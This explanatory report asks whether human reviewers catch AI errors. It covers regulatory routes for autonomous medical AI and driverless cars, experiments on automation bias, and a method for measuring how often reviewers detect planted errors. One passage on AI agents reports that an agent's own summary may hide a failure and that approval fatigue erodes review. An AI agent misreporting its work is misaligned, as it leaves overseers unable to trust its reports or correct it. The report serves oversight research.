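A company that keeps a radiologist in the process still has to use one of these routes. In October 2025 the developer Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to partly exempt software that helps radiologists find and diagnose abnormalities, or that moves urgent scans up the queue. The agency refused on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists its reasons, including variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices once they are on sale. The FDA evidently did not consider the radiologist an adequate substitute for its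 own review.

According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA suggested that developers use predetermined change control plans as another way to save time. In such a plan, the developer and the FDA agree in advance which changes the developer may make to a product without a new submission.

### Diagnosis without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The system screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, without an eye specialist interpreting the pictures.

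IDx filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and had a decision 89 days later, which is quicker than any of the medians in the table. The University of Iowa (2018), where researchers did the work behind the product, reported that the FDA had given it a "Breakthrough Device" designation, which brings expedited review. According to the agency's announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, the company also received intensive guidance while it developed the device. Nobody had yet removed the specialist when the FDA reviewed this first request, but later 510(k) submissions for the product took longer. The 510k Database lists one that took 181 days, decided in June 2021, and another that took 269 days, decided a year later.

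IDx's main burden was the evidence it needed before filing. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's result.

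Under thresholds fixed in advance, the software had to detect at least 85 percent of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5 percent of the others (its specificity). It detected 173 of 198, or 87.4 percent, and cleared 89.5 percent. These figures come from the 819 patients for whom both the software and the expert readers produced a usable result.

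A provider of an assistive tool can argue that the specialist using it will catch some of its mistakes. IDx could not argue this about the 25 patients its software missed, so it had to show that the system was accurate enough without a specialist. The FDA also required a training programme for operators, tests of whether the training worked and a protocol for deciding when a change to the software needed a new review.

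Doctors still have a role when IDx-DR is used. Under the FDA's instructions, physicians review the results and advise patients, and anyone with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, who can correct a false positive. A patient whose disease the software misses is only advised to test again later.

Later products have built on the precedent. In 2024 AEYE Health announced FDA clearance for autonomous eye screening with a handheld camera. Retinal Physician reports a sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent in the company's two studies and says more than 99 percent of patients received a result.

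Independent organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices against EU rules. In 2022 the company Oxipit won certification for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. ChestLink reports only the X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists.

Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara obtained a certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. In European screening programmes, two readers examine every mammogram, although around 97 percent are normal. Vara's software is now allowed to report the clearly normal ones without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others.

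*Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, in The Next Web, reports that the certificate is in risk class IIb, the same as the company's earlier ones. Femtech Insider reported that Vara had already won approval for its software as an "independent reader". Removing the radiologist therefore did not change the product's risk class or legal route in Europe, whereas it can in the United States. The notified body may still have asked for more evidence.

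Vara attributes its success to the years in which radiologists worked with its software. It has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019 and built a monitoring system that detects new equipment and changes in how many cancers each site finds. If these signals move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. Human review could most plausibly speed up later autonomy by letting a company count, while radiologists still read every mammogram, how many cancers they find in those its software would have cleared.

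But such a count has a weakness, because radiologists who see the software's result may look less carefully at a scan marked normal. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, it will come to light only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

The company's main published study, PRAIM, also cannot show how many cancers would go unnoticed if nobody read the scans the software cleared. In the study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. This is good evidence that radiologists can work well with the software. However, The Next Web points out that the study tested software that supported radiologists, not software working alone, and that the radiologists chose when to use it.

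Certification also does not put the system into use, because national guidelines govern screening, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately. The AI Act's duty of human oversight has been postponed for such devices, so Vara still has time to show that monitoring a site satisfies Article 14 when no one reads individual scans.

American breast imaging has not taken the same step. In May 2025 the FDA granted a De Novo request from Clairity for software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that the software works separately from the radiologist's reading, so it does not replace the radiologist's search for cancer. The newest chest X-ray systems also keep the radiologist involved. In June 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026)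 reported on two products that draft an entire report for a radiologist to review.

### Medicines factories

European regulators are considering stricter rules for how drug companies use AI in their factories. A proposed Annex 22 would be the first part dedicated to AI in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that keep medicines consistent and safe. Under the draft, companies could use generative AI for some non-critical tasks if a human reviewed its work, but not for critical tasks, even with a reviewer.

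According to GMP Compliance's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them where there is no direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, but qualified and trained staff must check the outputs. For example, a company might let a language model draft an internal training document for an expert to correct, but it could not let the model decide whether a batch of medicine was fit for sale, even if the same expert approved each decision.

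For critical uses, the draft accepts only models that do not learn once in operation and that always give the same output for the same input. The FDA, by contrast, can exempt clinical software from approval when a professional is able to check the basis of its recommendations. Under the draft, regulators would judge the type of model first, and a human reviewer could not make up for an unsuitable one.

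The rule may still change. The European Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 (RAPS, *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*) and closed it that October. GMP Publishing says many respondents opposed banning particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion of generative AI. Drapeau also thinks the ban may be dropped, and describes pressure to replace it with safeguards that include human accountability (*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, 2026).

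According to SciLife, a software vendor, the EMA inspectors planned to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, with no confirmed date for adoption. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated the text as a consultation draft on 19 October. A manufacturer planning a system now cannot assume that the final text will allow generative AI in critical work if a human reviews it, or that it will keep the ban.

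### California's permits for driverless cars

California sets out explicit stages for removing the human from a self-driving car. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, meaning use by the public. A safety driver watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. In Baum and Laux's terms, this arrangement is a switch. Utah uses similar stages in its pilot of automated prescription renewals.

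Companies that want to carry passengers also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues separate permits for services with and without a driver. A company may therefore be allowed to charge for rides with a safety driver well before it can charge for rides without one.

From the start, far more companies in California tested autonomous vehicles with a human driver than without one. The state approved its rules for driverless testing in February 2018, according to techyes.pages.dev, and the DMV could issue permits from early April. Waymo received the first in October. thevergetoday.pages.dev (2018) reported at the time that 60 companies were testing nearly 300 autonomous vehicles in the state. By December 2019, the number of companies with permits to test with a driver had risen to 65, but Streetsblog California (2019) found that Waymo was still the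 only one allowed to test without one.

In April 2026 California revised its autonomous vehicle rules and authorised heavy trucks, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Mishra (2026) reports that a manufacturer must now drive 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a permit also requires a "structured safety case", an organised argument that the manufacturer's hardware, software and operations are safe.

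The mileage requirement for light vehicles is modest. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would complete the 50,000 miles for a phase in 25 days. Permit holders together drove more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Driving 50,000 miles also shows little about serious crashes, since Americans drive tens of millions of miles for every road death. How long a company keeps its drivers probably depends on the safety case and its own confidence in its cars.

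Waymo took nearly five years to go from testing driverless cars to charging for driverless rides. It received its driverless test permit in October 2018. The CPUC allowed it to charge for rides with a safety driver in February 2022 and without one in August 2023. Using a safety driver therefore let Waymo start paid rides in California about 18 months earlier. Waymo has kept its permits since then. In August 2026 the CPUC approved a larger service in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and two new markets, Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

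The DMV let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, test without a driver in October 2020, two years after Waymo, but the CPUC let it charge for driverless rides in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise expand its paid service in San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

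On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The agency said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise could keep testing only with a human in the car. Cruise soon halted driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

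Tesla operates without the CPUC's autonomous permits. Every car in its Bay Area ride service has a human safety driver, and the state treats the service as a charter business, in the same category as a limousine company. This was the position on 6 December 2026, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on Sina Finance. In October 2025, Tesla received permission to serve San José's airport because restrictions on driverless cars at airports did not apply to it.

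Using human drivers let Tesla start its ride service under a charter licence, without the CPUC's autonomous permits. But that licence does not bring the company any closer to the permit it would need to remove the drivers. In December 2026 the CPUC made airport service easier for companies that already hold the right autonomous permit, which helps Waymo but does little for Tesla.

Nevada has treated the same companies differently. On 20 August 2026 its transportation authority approved paid rides in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. In the first 12 months, Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles and Waymo up to 1,000 (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). The approval shows that a state's rules, as well as the quality of the technology, affect whether a company needs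 a person in the car.

A project with a safety driver can still face legal trouble. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that in August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Those rules require both companies to begin with a driver on board.

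### Separating the reviewer's effect

Waymo spent 58 months between driverless testing and driverless fares, while Cruise spent 20 and lost its permits 16 months after it began charging fares. This comparison alone does not show that Waymo lasted because it kept its drivers longer, or that a longer period of human review is worthwhile for other companies.

The two companies differed in too many other ways for that conclusion to be reliable. Waymo had a longer history of development, different technology and a richer parent. It had also offered the public driverless rides around Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020, so its time with drivers in California is a poor measure of how much it relied on them overall. A cautious company may both keep its drivers longer and be more open with regulators after a crash. It might then keep its permits because of that openness, even if the extra months with drivers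 made no difference.

A safety driver might not have prevented Cruise's suspension. The driver might have noticed that someone was under the car and kept it still, but the DMV also objected to how the company had described the risks, which a driver would not have changed. Safety drivers can also fail at their task, as the prosecution of Uber's driver after a fatal crash in 2018 showed.

The medical examples have the same weakness. Vara, which read mammograms under European rules, reached autonomy after seven years of supervised use. IDx, which examined retinas under American rules, won authorisation with a trial of the autonomous system itself. With such different tasks and rules, the comparison is almost no help in judging whether a period of human review is the quicker route to approval.

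A better test would keep the product the same and vary only the review. A driverless-car company could introduce the same software in a dozen similar districts and choose at random where to remove the safety drivers first. If the company picked the districts itself, it would start where the cars already drive best, and those districts would look safer for that reason alone. The company could then record crashes, suspensions and how long each district took to reach a full service that was still running two years later.

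Breast screening is a more practical place to test this. A health authority could randomly assign screening sites either to let Vara's software clear normal mammograms alone or to have a radiologist read them as well. It would need to follow the women until their next screening to count the cancers each arrangement missed. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, did not make this comparison because radiologists read the scans in both of its groups.

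The FDA's policy change in January 2026 allows an easier comparison. Some programs that give clinicians a single recommendation no longer need FDA review, while similar programs that analyse images still do. Researchers could measure how long each kind took to reach hospitals before and after the change, and how many hospitals were still using it some years later. If the exempt programs began reaching hospitals sooner and the image-analysis programs did not, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much time the exemption saves. The comparison would not show whether clinicians were checking the recommendations.

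## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers can test whether reviewers check a system's output by showing them wrong outputs and counting the corrections. Teachers, bank staff, job screeners and doctors have taken part in such experiments. Many left errors uncorrected, including some they could have found by simple counting.

### Wrong grades and biased shortlists

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with an incorrect proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right mark. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers told a random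 subset of teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and told the rest that an AI system had.

They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair grade. With the harsh mark, the average distance was about 1.4 points when teachers believed a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 when they believed an AI system had. The difference is 0.2 points, or about 14 percent. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22 percent. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference.

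The teachers did badly under both labels. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, their final grades were 1.4 points off the correct one, which they could have found by counting ticks. With the lenient grade, they were about 1.9 points off. The list of correct answers made the task easier than real grading, and the teachers had no other work waiting. But the only reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some may have taken less care than they would with their own pupils.

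Teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that a deployer's most technically confident staff will make the best reviewers. Goulas and colleagues think the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. That explanation has weaker support than the main result, because the researchers asked about competence only after the grading, and teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions.

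Reviewers may also face errors that can't be seen in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications, while the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

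Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants picked a White majority about 90 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the researchers tried a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models, participants' choices followed it closely. The recommendations sometimes swayed even people who rated them as poor.

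Since the four candidates were about equally good, a reviewer could have defended any one of these shortlists. The bias appears only when someone compares many shortlists. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

The participants were not professional recruiters, but professionals have not done clearly better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played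 a game about repaying money. Staff earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on these tasks.

About a third of the staff decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

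The staff gave little weight to either model's advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Yet the advice changed whom they chose. Staff deciding without a model favoured women, those with the discriminatory model favoured men, and those with the fair model showed no gender preference. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

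A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of effective review. These professionals often overrode the models, but they did not target the discriminatory advice, and most would have earned more by following either model every time. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone was insufficient to prevent discrimination.

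Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, an AI matching system, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The evidence is valuable because the recruiters were doing their real jobs. But a list can be balanced by gender and still leave out the best candidates, so the comparison does not measure how often reviewers catch errors.

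### When a person and a system decide together

An earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, though the effect was small (g = −0.23). Giving a doctor software may improve her work, but if the software alone is more accurate than she is, putting her in charge of its output may make that output worse.

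People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (effect size 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One team covered by the review used the same study design for different tasks. People were right 55 percent of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were fake, compared with 73 percent for the AI and 69 percent for the two together. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the AI and 90 percent for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

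The systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, and the average loss may already have been shrinking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But if the pattern holds, a reviewer's job will get harder as systems improve, because once software outperforms her on ordinary cases, she can improve on its decisions only where she has knowledge the software lacks.

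*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although the two overlap. If a radiologist and a program both react to the same faint shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

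Radiologists can also make mistakes by accepting wrong suggestions from software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

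In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. A deployer that only asks reviewers how much they trust a system may therefore get a misleading answer. The paper contrasts its participants with 223 dermatologists in earlier work, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. How much clinicians rely on AI thus varies a great deal with task and setting.

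All of these medical results come from experiments. The PRAIM study of breast screening took place in ordinary clinics, but it measured what the doctors and the software achieved together, so it could not show how often the doctors corrected the software.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight, lists assumptions that organisations wrongly make about reviewers. They assume that automation does not influence a person's judgment, that the reviewer has real authority, that a system will hand over unusual cases, and that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. The paper also lists the assumptions that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. Research supports some explanations for missed errors much better than others.

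*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own, has the most direct support. The résumé experiment is good evidence of this because the same people showed no racial preference when they chose without recommendations. Goulas and colleagues also found teachers' marks drawn towards the proposed 5, but every teacher saw a proposed mark, so their comparison isolates the effect of the AI label, not of anchoring.

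*Missing information* also has experimental support, from the radiologists who did better when they knew more about the patient. A reviewer who has only the information the system had can check its reasoning but has little else to judge the decision by. The lender's clerk had even less than the system, only a name, a score and a "confirm" button.

The evidence on workload is less direct. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that mental load makes automation bias worse. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, users also defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify. Neither result establishes a safe minimum review time per case, though few people would consider the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged to be enough.

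The rarity of errors is a plausible reason for reviewers to miss them, since someone who finds nothing wrong in hundreds of files may stop looking. These experiments do not test that explanation, because their error rates were high. Every mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography study. A reviewer of a system that errs in 5 percent of cases would see mistakes far less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the high error rate as a reason not to apply the mammography figures directly to practice. Real reviewers could do worse, because they have less reason to be suspicious, or better, because nobody has set out to mislead them.

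The evidence on *lack of authority* comes mainly from interviews and cases. The EDPS describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even a reviewer with formal power may hesitate to overrule a system if she expects trouble when the system turns out to have been right. None of the experiments described here varied how much authority reviewers had, so they cannot show how much difference it makes.

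Loss of skill takes time to appear, so a half-hour experiment will miss it. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies of sustained AI use that report weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice abnormalities. It connects these findings to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is to step in.

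### Repeated use and AI agents

Reviewers change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They propose measuring several effects separately:

- The *immediate effect* (δ) compares people using the system for the first time with people who have never used it.
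- The *habituation effect* (Δ) compares people who have used it all along with people using it for the first time.
- The *skilling effect* (λ) compares people who have just lost the system with people who never had it.

The overall effect of introducing the system (τ) is the immediate effect (δ) plus the habituation effect (Δ). Suppose a tool raises doctors' accuracy by 4 percentage points on the first day, but after six months habituation has lowered it by 6. The overall effect is then a loss of 2 points. A one-day trial would have shown only the 4-point gain and supported adopting the tool. If the skilling effect is also negative, the same doctors will do worse during an outage than colleagues who never had the tool.

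Many trials decide at random, patient by patient, whether a doctor sees the software's advice. The results can mislead, because a doctor who handles one patient without the software may still be influenced by having used it on the previous ten. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the doctors instead. Some use the software throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at staggered times. Each effect then has a suitable comparison group, although the trial may need more doctors for a precise answer.

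Reviewers do not necessarily improve with experience. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

AI agents are harder to review because the reviewer must judge a chain of actions instead of one output. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent produces plans, messages and intermediate results faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly stops to ask for permission. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. The agent's own report may also hide a failure.

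A test built for single decisions would miss most of this. If an agent handles insurance claims, a tester would have to plant an error partway through the work, such as a document attached to the wrong patient's file, and follow it with a normal-looking final summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary will approve the work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may use people's approvals to train later systems, so careless approvals could shape how future agents behave.

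### Measuring the detection rate

A deployer can run a seeded-error test on its own reviewers with fairly ordinary resources:

1. Collect cases whose correct outcome is settled, such as closed files on which two experienced people reached the same answer independently.
2. In some of them, replace the system's output with a plausible wrong one. Use the kinds of mistake the system really makes, in both directions, since the Greek teachers treated harsh and lenient errors differently.
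3. Leave the correct output in the others.
4. Mix both kinds into the reviewers' normal queue, and stop the resulting decisions before they reach a real person. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which cases are tests.
5. Calculate the detection rate and the wrong override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers made wrong.
6. Repeat the test at regular intervals, and whenever the model or the workload changes.

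Deployers are likely to neglect the wrong override rate, although the final error rate depends on it heavily. If *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the wrong override rate, then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part of the formula is the mistakes that reviewers miss, and the second is the mistakes they add. Consider 10,000 cases and reviewers who catch 65 percent of errors:

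| System errors | Errors corrected | Wrong override rate | Errors added | Final errors | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 325 | 1% | 95 | 270 | 4.2% |
| 500 | 325 | 4% | 380 | 555 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 65 | 1% | 99 | 134 | 1.6% |

With a 5 percent system error rate and 1 percent wrong overrides, review cuts the final error rate to 2.7 percent. If wrong overrides rise to 4 percent, the final error rate is about 5.6 percent, which is higher than it would be without review. The break-even wrong override rate is *ed*/(1 − *e*), or 3.4 percent here. Anyone judging reviewers by their override rate would probably prefer those with 4 percent wrong overrides, because they change more cases.

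The last row of the table shows what happens when the provider improves the system. The reviewers are just as accurate as before, but the software now errs in only 1 percent of cases, so they have far fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. As a result, review now increases the number of errors by a third, whereas before the improvement it nearly halved them. A deployer therefore has to redo the calculation after every substantial update, even if its reviewers' accuracy hasn't changed.

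The formula weights all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. Refusing necessary treatment may do far more harm than paying for an unnecessary test, so a review that adds twenty wrongful payments to prevent ten wrongful refusals could well be worthwhile. The deployer can calculate the two kinds of error separately and decide openly how much weight to give each.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 65 of 100 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 55 to 74 percent. Wrong overrides are rarer, so measuring them takes more cases. If reviewers wrongly override 3 of 300 correct outputs, the measured rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 3 percent, which is close to the break-even point in the first example.

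Seeded tests may also overstate how reliably reviewers catch errors. Planting mistakes makes errors more common than usual, reviewers who know about the tests may concentrate harder, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Senior staff can check this by re-examining a random set of real decisions without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's conclusion.

Bias of the kind in the résumé experiment needs a different test, because no individual decision is wrong. The tester can send reviewers matched pairs of files that differ only in a name or another sign of the applicant's group, and compare how often each version succeeds. If the gap widens when reviewers see the system's recommendation, the recommendation is part of the cause.

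### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the automated output is meant to counter anchoring, but it does not remove deference. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends this order to clinicians, along with practice on deliberately wrong AI recommendations. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed a rating because the AI flagged something they had overlooked. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves, which was also the main reason when trainees changed only their confidence in a rating.

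Recording the reviewer's first judgment is still useful because it lets the deployer see every case in which the system changed the reviewer's mind. With seeded errors, the deployer can also see how often the change was for the worse. However, a reviewer who has to decide every case from scratch saves little time with the software.

The radiology experiment provides better support for giving reviewers independent information about the case, but they need to be able to use it. In an earlier version of that paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that unless doctors' mistakes in combining evidence can be corrected, each case should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. Information that reviewers find themselves can even do harm. When Recchia and colleagues let people check a language model's answers by searching online, the participants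 became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

In another experiment, the same team showed some participants the model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The technique may be worth testing for deployers who worry mainly about missed errors, provided they also measure how often reviewers override correct decisions.

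Requiring reviewers to give written reasons is popular, but there is little direct evidence that it works. None of the experiments with teachers, résumé screeners or bank staff made people justify each decision in writing. A sensible rule would require reasons whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the automated decision, because if only overrides need a written explanation, a tired reviewer has an incentive to agree.

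The case for caseload limits rests on the findings about mental load and on data from the recruitment platform, where longer deliberation was associated with fairer lists. Careful recruiters might choose to deliberate longer, so the data do not prove that giving everyone more time would help. The EDPS recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers to protect their attention. Both proposals are reasonable, but a deployer should run seeded tests at different caseloads before relying on any particular limit.

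Explanations of the system's output have helped less than hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. The sepsis review cites a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased model's output, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. This may be because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

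Feedback may change that. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's review. In studies that gave people explanations and also told them how their decisions turned out, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. This compares different studies, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the complaint of the European bank and recruitment staff that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. In many jobs the true outcome takes months to emerge or is never known, but a deployer can give feedback on seeded errors the same day.

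Warnings do little by themselves. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, and her team is developing training based on that idea. Wilson and colleagues report that choices against racial stereotypes rose by 13 percent when people first took a test of unconscious associations, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

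### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green thinks improving reviewers is the wrong goal for public policy. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

His second objection, which follows from the first, is that requiring human oversight can make an unsuitable system look acceptable. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". If the reviewers cannot recognise a false match, the requirement has made the technology easier to adopt without making it much safer. Legislators may then feel they have dealt with the risk and stop asking whether the agency should use the system at all.

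Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than removing human reviewers and letting algorithms decide or banning algorithms altogether. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy would be rejected whatever human oversight the agency planned.

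One reply is that human oversight sometimes works, so the law should require tests of it. The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger and British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. The recruitment platform is a newer example. These cases show that the evidence is more mixed than a general statement about what people can do would suggest, but they do little to weaken Green's proposal, because its first stage would require an agency to produce such test results.

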